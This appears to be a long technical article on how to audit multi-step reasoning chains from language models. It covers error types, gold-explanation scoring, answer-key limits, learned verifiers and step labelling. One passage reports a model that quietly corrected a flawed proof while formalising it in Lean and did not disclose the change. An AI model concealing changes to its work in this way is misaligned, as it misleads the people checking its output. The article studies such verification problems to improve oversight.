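# Auditing long multi-step explanations from language models

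## What an auditor of a long explanation has to decide

Large language models answer questions and carry out tasks by generating text. Since about 2022, developers have had these models write out intermediate reasoning before giving an answer, mainly because this improves the answers. It also lets others check the reasoning for mistakes. Auditing an explanation means doing this check and deciding how far to trust the explanation. A "verifier" is whoever or whatever does the checking, which may be a person, another language model or an ordinary program.

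The auditor reads a chain (also called a "reasoning trace" or "chain of thought"), which is the ordered steps a model gives in support of an answer. A step is one claim in the chain, together with the inference meant to support it. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes several ways to divide a chain, from splitting the text at every sentence to asking a language model to divide it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows a single claim to be anything from a short statement to an entire theorem or proof.

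### A five-step chain with three errors

You et al. illustrate the main kinds of error with a school algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The faulty chain runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Claim | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x. | None |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | None |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. | Ungrounded: the problem gives 2/5 |
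| 4 | So 5x = 9x − 20. | Invalid: 3 times 7 is 21 |
| 5 | So x = 5. | Propagated error |

Step 3 miscopies the problem, so it is ungrounded, meaning that it gets the supplied information wrong. Step 4 is invalid because it multiplies incorrectly, since 3(3x − 7) is 9x − 21. A valid step follows from its premises, whether or not they are right. Step 5 is therefore valid, because 5x = 9x − 20 gives 4x = 20 and x = 5. But step 5 is not sound, because it relies on step 4. A sound step is a valid step whose premises either come with the question or are themselves sound. A step that is valid but unsound because it relies on an earlier error is a propagated error. The correct chain goes from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14 and then to x = 14, which checks out because 14/35 is 2/5.

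The labels matter when someone tries to repair the chain. Correcting only the multiplication in step 4 gives 5x = 9x − 21 and x = 21/4. Every inference after step 3 is now valid, but the answer is still wrong because step 4 has changed from an invalid step to a propagated error. A verifier can also wrongly accept step 5 as sound because it assumes step 4 is correct. The ARES scoring method (You et al.) was built to prevent that mistake.

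Soundness is relative to the statements given in the question. You et al. take those statements as true and leave their accuracy to an outside check, so a sound chain can end in a false answer if the question contains a false fact.

Many audits report only the first error, here step 3. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three leading models. They defined the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the chain's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. They chose the earliest false step over the most damaging one because damage is harder to judge and the judgments are less reliable. Even so, in their pilot study, pairs of annotators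 agreed about 86% of the time on whether a chain contained an error, but only about 43% of the time on exactly where it began.

### Four verdicts

An auditor may have to decide any of four things about an explanation: whether the answer is right, whether every step is sound, whether the explanation is complete, and whether the stated steps are what produced the answer. Checking the answer is enough for someone who only needs the result, but not for a student who wants to learn the method.

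A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. Most of the false steps did little harm. Eight were in reasoning that the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the requested result. In the other two solutions, the argument for the answer failed. One of them answered a question that asked, in part, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers its resonance frequency. The model answered "down" and justified this by a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The answer happened to be right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

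Two cases out of 237 are weak evidence of how often this happens, and the rate surely depends on the problems and the models. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark, ProcessBench, in which invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

An auditor's judgment of the answer also tends to affect its judgment of the steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it, certified as correct. Seeing the reference answer raised the share of wrong-answer chains that the models flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence of improvement on the 24 chains with a right answer and a false step. The researchers then told seven of the models that a chain's own wrong answer was the correct one. The share of these chains flagged was 66 percentage points lower than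 with the true reference answer, and well below the share flagged with no answer supplied. The models were often checking the conclusion when they appeared to be checking the argument. Reference answers can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

An explanation is complete if it leads from question to answer without a significant gap. Suppose the correct algebra chain went straight from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to x = 14. The conclusion still follows, so no remaining step is unsound, but the reader has to supply the missing algebra. Lee and Hockenmaier note more generally that removing a step from a correct chain leaves the next step valid but makes its origin unclear. Graders treat such gaps differently. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing justification as an error if the claim is plausible.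 One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) applies the stricter standard of a mathematics olympiad, where an unjustified key claim or a missing case fails the whole solution. The same chain can therefore pass one audit and fail the other even if both auditors read it correctly.

Readers differ on how large a gap has to be before it counts. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the near-trivial fact that a part of something is present in that thing, which annotators of one dataset treated as a necessary step and annotators of another did not.

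Some gaps are fatal to an argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes one in a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote the proof and then translated it into Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The kernel accepted the reductions, but at the last step Fukui had to write down, as a separate claim, something the whole argument depended on. The manuscript had passed over this claim and contained no proof of it.

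The remaining verdict concerns faithfulness, the degree to which the stated steps produced the model's answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates this from whether the steps are correct. Suppose a model memorized the answer to the fraction problem, 14, during training and then writes out a correct and complete derivation. The derivation played no part in producing the answer. To test for this, the paper proposes changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If an experimenter replaces 2/5 with 3/5 in the written chain and lets the model continue from there, a model that works from its steps should arrive at 21/4, while one that answers from memory will probably still give 14.

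An explanation can also be faithful but unsound. If the model really did miscopy the fraction and get the multiplication wrong, the five-step chain above would be a faithful record of bad reasoning. However, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, many papers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and with earlier steps, which is much closer to soundness.

### Marking against a gold explanation

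The older way to grade an explanation is to compare it with a gold explanation, a stored one that people have written or approved. *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) reviews the datasets that made this possible. In one example, the question is when Erik Watts's father was born, and the gold explanation consists of two facts from an encyclopedia: Erik Watts is the son of the wrestler Bill Watts, and Bill Watts was born on May 5, 1939.

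A model under test returns an answer and the facts it relied on, and a program compares those facts with the gold ones. Precision (P) is the share of the model's facts that are in the gold explanation. Recall (R) is the share of the gold facts that the model returned. A model that returns only the birth date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, since everything it cites is relevant but the link from son to father is missing. A model that returns both facts and a stray sentence about Bill Watts's career has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is about 0.67 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Exact match gives credit only when the two sets are identical.

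Recall and precision also describe verifiers. A verifier's recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

Marking of this kind takes little work once the gold explanations exist, and it roughly measures relevance (the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question) and completeness. It does not check inference. A model that returns both facts about the Watts family gets full marks for its explanation even if it guessed the date or drew the wrong conclusion from those facts. The method also assumes that the question has only one sensible route to its answer. That is nearly true of the Watts question, but less true of another example in the survey, which asks for a force that produces heat and has a gold explanation of five general facts about sticks, rubbing and friction.

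### Why length matters now

A reader can easily check two facts or five steps by eye, but in 2026 models produce arguments that no single reader can check line by line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had written the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Fukui, the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the version in ordinary language at 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, and later called that figure a joke.) Reading 60,000 pages would take 600 days at a hundred pages a day, which is much too fast for reading mathematics carefully. Within a week,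 a rewrite had cut the Lean code to 112,827 lines, which is still more than two thousand pages at fifty lines to the page.

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without reading it. The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is based on repeated mechanical checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent proof checkers accepted it. For the Lean text, these checks establish that the theorem is true and that every step is sound.

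A Lean check would not settle whether an explanation in prose is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a model a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a proof that passed. The check confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches, though no proven error, between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the Lean code released with it.

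Length is less of an obstacle when a formal proof exists and the only question is whether the theorem holds. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured a set of Lean proofs that OpenAI released in August and found that the statements a person has to read make up 0.263% of the code, because the kernel checks the rest. But the reader must also compare the proofs' own definitions of 218 terms with the standard meanings, and most explanations that models write have no formal version. Even in computational research, where outsiders could in principle rerun everything, they often lack the materials to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% come with released code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

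The auditor of a long written explanation has to work without reading all of it, and usually without a kernel. A gold explanation cannot cover every correct way of reaching an answer, so the auditor starts by labelling single steps. The auditor then splits the chain into parts that a verifier can check separately, and combines the scores so that an early error does not distort later scores. Next, the auditor chooses what a person will read and allows for the possibility that the author of the chain is hiding an error. The auditor also has to test separately whether the stated steps produced the answer, and finally estimate how many errors the audit missed.

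## Why no answer key can cover every correct explanation

A single gold explanation is a poor answer key for a question with several sensible routes to its answer, and longer explanations usually allow more routes. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020), a collection of long explanations, pairs each of 5,114 science questions from American school exams with one gold explanation, assembled from a store of 9,216 short facts. The average explanation has six facts, and some have 16. One person wrote each explanation and another reviewed it, which together took about 15 minutes.

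The writers had a lot of freedom. One question asks what happens as a sample of water turns to ice, and the answer is that the arrangement of the molecules changes. The gold explanation has eight facts, including "ice is a kind of solid" and "to turn means to change", because the explanations were meant to make sense to a five-year-old. An explanation for a teenager could leave out most of these facts and still be correct.

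### Counting the candidates

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k facts from a store of n, so choosing six from 9,000 gives about 7 × 10²⁰ sets for each question. Nearly all of these sets are useless because most of the facts are unrelated to the question, so it is fairer to count only sets of related facts. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) had science teachers rate facts for about 4,400 of the WorldTree questions. Their ratings average roughly 14 core or important facts per question, and roughly 23 that are at least relevant. Choosing six from 14 gives 3,003 sets, and six from 23 gives 100,947.

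Many of these candidate sets would fail as explanations. Six important facts about freezing might all concern temperature, with nothing to connect it to the arrangement of molecules. Ratings of single facts don't show this, so someone has to judge each set as a whole. At a minute per set, judging 3,003 sets takes 50 hours. Doing this for all 4,400 questions would take one person about 110 years of full-time work, and would cover only explanations with exactly six facts.

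In principle, a shorter key could list only the minimal complete sets of facts, which become incomplete if any fact is removed. This would be enough because a complete explanation stays complete when a true fact is added. But someone still has to find the minimal sets, and there may be many. An argument with six places to fill, and two interchangeable facts for each, has 2⁶ = 64 of them.

Writers also divide the same argument into different numbers of steps. A 20-step chain has 19 boundaries between neighbouring steps, and a writer can remove any combination of them by merging the steps on either side, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to present the argument. Not all of them are acceptable. Merging two lines of algebra is usually harmless, but merging ten may leave a gap the reader can't fill, and a judge has to read the whole chain to tell whether it does.

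### What the teachers found

Jansen and colleagues studied this problem because their models kept getting low scores for explanations that looked good. One question was what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One model's explanation was that wind and water move soil, tree roots reduce this, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and more deforestation means more erosion. The two explanations share no facts, so automatic scoring rated the model's explanation as neither relevant nor complete.

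To find out how much the gold explanations left out, the team needed ratings of other facts. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million ratings, so they trained two language models to retrieve likely facts, took the top 20 from each, and added any gold facts that both models had missed. This gave about 29 facts per question and 126,000 in total. Three science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience rated the facts as irrelevant (0), extra detail (1), important (2) or core (3). Two teachers rated most of the facts independently.

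The teachers rated 98.5% of the gold facts as relevant, but they also found 80,600 relevant facts that the gold explanations did not use, about four times the number of gold facts. They rated 43,600 of these unused facts as important or core.

Those totals are approximate. Two teachers gave a fact the same rating 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), adjusts the rate of agreement p for the rate c expected by chance. Here κ was 0.46, which is usually considered moderate. Nearly all the disagreements were by one point, often because some teachers wanted a fuller explanation than others did. The team averaged each pair of ratings and rounded up, which inflates the totals because a fact counts as relevant even if one teacher called it irrelevant and the other called it an extra detail. But the totals also omit some relevant facts that weren't on the shortlists, since the teachers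 never saw them.

The extra ratings changed which model looked best at ranking facts. The team scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct facts are nearer the top of the list. With only gold facts counted as correct, RoBERTa led with 0.57 and TFR-BERT came last with 0.49. With every important or core fact counted as correct, TFR-BERT led with 0.63 and RoBERTa had 0.61. Each model had an advantage under the answer key that matched its training data, since RoBERTa had trained on the gold explanations and TFR-BERT on the teachers' ratings.

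The most telling part of the study is a manual check of 50 questions, which compared three systems that each returned about eight facts. T5 generated its explanations as text, TFR-BERT returned its top-ranked facts, and Schema filled in templates of facts that often go together. The automatic relevance score was the share of facts that the teachers had rated above zero. An explanation passed the automatic completeness test only if it had every gold fact that the teachers had rated important or core. Experts then rated the unrated facts and judged whether each explanation was complete.

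| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, experts | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schema | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Completeness at least doubled for every system when experts judged the explanations instead of the answer key. The automatic scores were also wrong about how the systems compared. By those scores, Schema gave complete explanations twice as often as T5, but the experts found no difference between them. On relevance, Schema ranked first by the automatic score and last by the experts' judgments. The error differs in size between systems, so adding a fixed correction to every score would not fix the ranking.

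For example, one of Schema's explanations failed the automatic test, though the experts judged it complete. The question was which of several things generates waves that can travel through a vacuum, and the answer is a light bulb. The gold explanation includes the facts that visible light is a kind of light and that light can travel through a vacuum. Schema's explanation instead included the facts that electromagnetic waves can travel through a vacuum and that light travels fastest through one. It failed because it contained only half of the highly rated gold facts.

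Fifty questions is a small sample. A score of 0.44 means 22 complete explanations, with a standard error of about 0.07, so T5 and Schema could differ even though they tied. One of the paper's authors made the first round of completeness judgments, although a teacher agreed with 89% of them. Neither problem could explain T5's increase from about 5 complete explanations to 22.

Two misprints in the paper by Jansen and colleagues could mislead anyone who reuses these scores. The paper prints the F1 formula without its factor of 2, though the results include it. For example, TFR-BERT's relevance of 0.72 and graded completeness of 0.59 on the 50 questions give the reported F1 of 0.65 only if the factor is included. The appendix also calculates completeness by dividing by the number of facts the model returned, while the text defines it as a share of the gold facts.

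A full answer key for completeness would take far more work than one for relevance. Relevance is rated one fact at a time, so a store of n facts needs n ratings per question. Forty million ratings is too many for three teachers, but could be feasible with more money or a good automatic rater. Completeness has to be judged for a whole set of facts, and n facts form 2ⁿ sets, so every extra fact doubles the number of sets to judge. The 23 or so relevant facts for one question alone form more than eight million sets. (A formal proof checker needs no such list because it accepts any valid proof.) Relevance is also less clear-cut than these counts suggest, since the teachers reported that it was hard to rate a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation, and a fact that one explanation needs may be redundant in another.

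### Longer keys and looser matching

The obvious fix is to store several correct explanations for each question. Jhamtani and Clark (2020) did this in *Learning to Explain* for QASC, a set of science questions in which two facts explain each answer. For example, air that heats unevenly can be used to produce electricity because uneven heating produces wind, and wind can produce electricity. QASC came with one gold pair of facts per question. Jhamtani and Clark added up to ten candidate pairs for each question to create eQASC. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the researchers counted it as valid only if at least two of them said it was.

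About 26% of the 98,780 candidates were valid, or 2.6 per question. The judges' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. For about a quarter of the questions, none of the ten candidates was valid, even though QASC had a gold pair for each of these questions. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) contrasts the 76% of questions that had a valid candidate with the 90% that the best models answered correctly, and concludes that explaining the answers is harder than giving them. But the 76% also depends on how Jhamtani and Clark found their candidates. A search engine picked facts that shared words with the question, the answer and each other, and kept ten pairs per question. The store of 17 million facts contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ pairs, so the ten candidates are weak evidence of how many valid pairs exist.

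Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, had people write the alternatives instead. For each of 4,588 questions about Wikipedia articles, three crowdworkers each wrote an explanation as a set of short statements relating two things, such as "Malfunkshun / is / a rock band". To score a new explanation, a program pairs its statements with those of a stored one, rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and looks for the pairing with the highest total. It repeats this for all three stored explanations and keeps the best match. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation with three statements is paired with a stored one with five, and the similarities are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63 and recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38.

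Inoue and colleagues tested the method on explanations that qualified people had written for 100 questions. These should have scored close to 100, but their average F1 was 69.0 against one stored explanation, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. The third stored explanation helped less than the second, and the human explanations still lost about a quarter of the marks. A crude program that extracted the main verb and a neighbouring phrase from each supporting sentence scored 55.4.

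Some of the loss comes from wording. The program measures how similar two phrases are by counting the characters that must change to turn one into the other. If we divide that count by the length of the longer phrase and subtract the result from 1, "is in" and "is not in" have a similarity of 0.56, while "is located in" and "is a town in" have only 0.46. A modern language model would compare meanings much better, but it still couldn't match a correct explanation to a stored one that uses different steps. Jansen and colleagues doubt that either multiple gold explanations or alignment will scale to longer explanations.

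Another fix is to drop the stored explanation and score systems using ratings of individual facts. The organisers of the 2021 TextGraphs shared task, a competition to rank facts for WorldTree questions, did this with the teachers' ratings. On the competition's forum, a competitor, mdda (2021, *Evaluation Criteria*), objected that this scoring did little to reward systems for finding facts that fit together, because they could do well by guessing the teachers' rating of each fact separately. Peter Jansen, one of the organisers, replied that the problem was unsolved, and that a dataset could currently measure relevance or completeness but not both. He hoped that a system that found all the relevant facts would probably have everything it needed for a complete explanation.

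A system can also pass an automatic completeness test by returning too many facts. When Jansen and colleagues combined the output of their three systems, the share of explanations that passed rose to 0.61, from 0.50 for TFR-BERT alone. But the combined explanations had 30 facts on average instead of eight, and about a third of those facts were irrelevant by the teachers' ratings, so a reader would have to pick out the ones that made up the argument.

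### Scores that drift from readers' judgments

Even for short explanations, matching a key is a poor guide to what readers find useful. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions about Wikipedia and select the sentences that support each answer. They took ten real systems from a public leaderboard and made five artificial ones, including one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated one system's output on 25 questions. The researchers compared rankings of the systems by automatic scores with rankings by readers' ratings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Most values were below 0.5.

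The match also seemed to get worse over time. When Schuff and colleagues calculated τ for the systems submitted in each 12-month period, it fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative values. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. This is plausible because the leaderboard ranked systems by a single score and developers worked to raise it. But the trend rests on at most ten real systems, each with five raters, so it could easily be noise.

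Readers' ratings cannot replace an answer key either. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred and trusted one decision aid but performed better with another. An unsound explanation can also persuade readers.

### Errors in the gold explanations

So far the gold explanations have counted as correct, if incomplete as a list. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked whether they are. They sampled explanations from WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people explain why one sentence implies the other. Researchers translated each explanation into formal logic and asked whether the answer followed. On average across the three datasets, it did not follow in 57.66% of cases. The rate was 61.23% for WorldTree, 74.51% for QASC and 37.25% for e-SNLI. (The paper's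 text gives 62.74% for QASC, but its table of results supports the higher figure.)

Many of these failures are mild. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The gold explanation is roughly that seed type is inherited, that inherited traits are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired traits. For the answer to follow, the environment must affect *only* acquired traits, and Valentino and colleagues were willing to read the explanation that way. The argument also needs a premise connecting a change in the environment with the environment itself. The writer left this premise out, but most readers would supply it without noticing.

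Excluding the less worrying cases, which needed only a plausible extra premise, the share of invalid explanations falls to about 22% for WorldTree, 53% for QASC and 20% for e-SNLI. One QASC question asks what group of animals chordates belong to, and the gold answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates have a closed circulatory system and so do vertebrates. But sharing a feature doesn't put one group inside the other. The answer is also backwards, because vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates.

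The exact rates are uncertain. Two annotators chose the same category for about 72% of the explanations they both checked. The researchers sampled 100 explanations from each dataset, but the percentages they report correspond to counts out of about 50. Still, the WorldTree result fits well with the teachers' ratings. The teachers found nearly every gold fact relevant, and Valentino and colleagues found that the facts often didn't add up to a valid argument, which a person checking the facts one at a time can miss.

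An auditor will reject good work if the answer key omits a correct explanation, and will give a model full marks for a bad argument if the key contains the same argument.

### How many examples a verifier needs

A verifier might learn from gold explanations to recognise correct ones that nobody has stored. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples this takes. In their model, a verifier reads a problem and the chain so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right, and uses examples to choose among them. The number of examples needed depends on how many correct chains each problem has and how many of them the learner sees.

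Suppose each problem has at most k correct chains, and the learner gets all of them for every problem in its sample. It can then work out what the errors look like. It arranges the correct chains as a tree that branches where they differ, and any step that leaves the tree is wrong. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the sample. If a candidate fails on more than a share ε of all problems, the chance that it makes no mistakes on m random problems is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

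m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|. With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 369 problems. But the list of correct chains must be complete, because the learned verifier rejects any sound chain that the list omits, just as an answer key would.

Suppose a problem may have any number of correct chains, and the learner sees one at random. It can no longer infer that other chains are wrong, so it has only correct examples to learn from. Balcan and colleagues require the verifier never to accept a faulty chain, but let it reject a share η of the correct ones. Their method keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new chain only if all those candidates do. The candidate that is always right is never eliminated, so the method never accepts a faulty chain.

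The danger is that it rejects too many correct chains. Each remaining candidate may wrongly reject only a few, but if they reject different ones, the losses add up. The proof therefore has to consider every group of candidates that might remain together, and H has 2^|H| subsets. Taking the logarithm of that number gives |H| ln 2, so the bound becomes

m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε).

This grows in proportion to |H| itself. With the same million candidates and η = 0.1, it comes to about 139 million examples.

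A cleverer method could not do much better in general, and Balcan and colleagues prove this with a single problem. They divide all chains into |H| equal groups, one of which, chosen at random, is faulty. Each candidate verifier rejects one group and accepts the rest. A correct example rules out only its own group as the faulty one. With eight groups and two examples, at least six groups could still be faulty. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct chains must accept some from at least two of those six, so it has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty chain. The same argument works for any number of groups, and the learner needs a number of examples proportional to |H| to avoid this risk.

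This is a worst case, built so that each example reveals as little as possible. The linear bound matters when H is large and has no helpful structure, but it is not much of an obstacle when H is small, as when an auditor is choosing among ten language models to use as verifiers.

The logarithmic bound returns if H is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, H also contains the verifier that accepts exactly the chains both accept. Suppose, for example, that there are n possible axioms and each candidate verifier allows a different subset of them. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. The learner collects the axioms that appear in correct chains and accepts a new chain only if it uses no others. It soon sees the common axioms, and missing a rare one makes it reject few correct chains. The same approach works for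 puzzles in which a chain is a series of moves and the learner must learn which moves are legal.

An auditor can't get this benefit by adding the missing intersections to H. In the example with |H| groups, that produces one verifier for each non-empty set of groups to reject, or 2^|H| − 1 verifiers, and the logarithm of that number is again about |H| ln 2. The structure helps only when correct reasoning is made of reusable parts, and it isn't clear how far that is true of explanations in ordinary language. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether other assumptions could avoid the linear bound. They also show that the bound is logarithmic again for any finite H if each example is labelled with its first faulty step and the new chains come from the same source as the labelled ones.

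## Labelling single steps by hand or by sampled continuations

An auditor without a complete answer key can check whether each step in a chain follows from the question and the earlier steps. If every step does, the whole chain is sound, because each step relies only on the question and on earlier sound steps. Checking a chain of n steps therefore takes n judgements, however many other correct chains exist.

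Checking steps one at a time misses omissions. Suppose a question asks for all the primes between 20 and 40, and a chain correctly shows that 23, 29 and 31 are prime. Every step is sound, but 37 is missing. Checking single steps also misses chains that answer the wrong question. If the fraction problem had asked for the denominator, every step in a chain ending at x = 14 could be sound, but the right answer would be 35.

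The auditor has to start from the question to catch these faults. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) automated this for answers about long documents. A language model reads the question without the answer and lists everything the question asks for. It then checks whether the answer supplies each item, with some support from the document. Of 6,834 answers from seven datasets used to train language models, 7.2% supplied none of the items. The model also judged that 23.3% of the steps in the answers did not follow from their inputs.

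### Labels from people

The best-known collection of hand-labelled steps is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition mathematics problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so a negative step is not necessarily false.

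The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to steer them towards one route. Withholding the solution avoids the main problem with gold explanations. But knowing the answer may have influenced some of the labels, as it influenced the language models that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions.

The PRM800K project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the team removed quality checks and unfinished work. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The team chose most of the solutions over ten rounds. In each round, it trained a verifier on the labels so far and sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that this verifier rated most highly. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions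 reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct, and the dataset can't be used to estimate how often the model made mistakes.

The labels were meant for training a process reward model, a verifier that takes a problem and a chain and estimates the probability that each step is correct. Once trained, it can label chains that nobody has read. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to choose the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The chosen solutions were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right.

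For about 95% of the labels, the labeller stopped at the first negative step. This saves work, because judging a whole solution whose answer is hard to check already means finding its first mistake, and recording where that mistake is takes almost no extra work. Stopping there also simplified the comparison with the verifier trained on final answers, since both verifiers learn that a wrong solution contains a mistake and the step labels add only its location. Later steps are also harder to label, because a labeller could defend either label for a propagated error. However, the labels don't show how many separate mistakes a chain contains, which someone repairing it would need to know.

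Labelling steps by hand is slow. At a minute per label, PRM800K would take one person about nine years of full-time work, and a single 200-step chain would take more than three hours. Steps in research-level mathematics would probably take longer than a minute each, and few people have the expertise to label them.

Even careful labellers disagree about single steps. To test the LongForge labels, Chen and colleagues had two doctoral students independently check 346 answers. For each answer, each student judged which steps were supported, compared those judgements with the language model's, and rated the match as consistent, a minor deviation (one step judged differently) or a major deviation (usually two or more). The students gave the same rating for only 67% of the answers. Their ratings matched at least 95% of the time on how much evidence an answer used, how deep its reasoning was and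 whether it was complete. Most of the disagreement was about whether individual steps were supported.

The students agreed much more often, 91% of the time, on whether a deviation was major. The model's judgements of single steps matched the stricter student's 92.8% of the time. At that rate, the model and the student would still disagree on about 14 steps in a 200-step chain.

Some of the disagreement depends on what the labeller has to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels the steps of models that search for information before they answer. When a stronger model checked the labels, agreement was high for answers (kappa 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and barely better than chance for reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps were labelled by whether they added "new useful information", which is a matter of taste. Whether a step follows from its premises is a better-defined question, though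 the LongForge students found it the hardest to agree on.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Instead of asking anyone to judge a step, a program can test whether a model can still solve the problem after it. The program cuts the chain after step t and has a language model write R continuations from there, each ending in an answer. The score of this partial chain, or prefix, is the share of continuations that reach the known correct answer:

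score(t) = (continuations with the correct answer)/R.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems. The labels were either soft (the score itself) or hard (1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise).

To test the hard labels, they hand-labelled 160 steps from solutions to primary-school word problems. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels matched the hand labels. Two older methods that compare each step with a stored solution reached at most 76%. This fits the previous section's finding that a correct step need not appear in the stored explanation.

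The 86% is probably too high for an auditor with a new question, because the model writing the continuations had trained on a dataset that included the questions behind the 160 steps. When Wang and colleagues removed those questions from another model's training data, its labels became noticeably worse.

The scores are also noisy. The score of a prefix with true success rate p, estimated from R continuations, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). With p = 0.5 and R = 16 this is 0.125, so a prefix with an even chance of success will often score below 0.4 or above 0.6. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

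Scoring every prefix of a 200-step chain with R = 16 continuations per prefix requires 3,200 continuations. If each continuation is about as long as the part of the chain it replaces, the average length is 100 steps, and the model writes about 320,000 steps to check 200.

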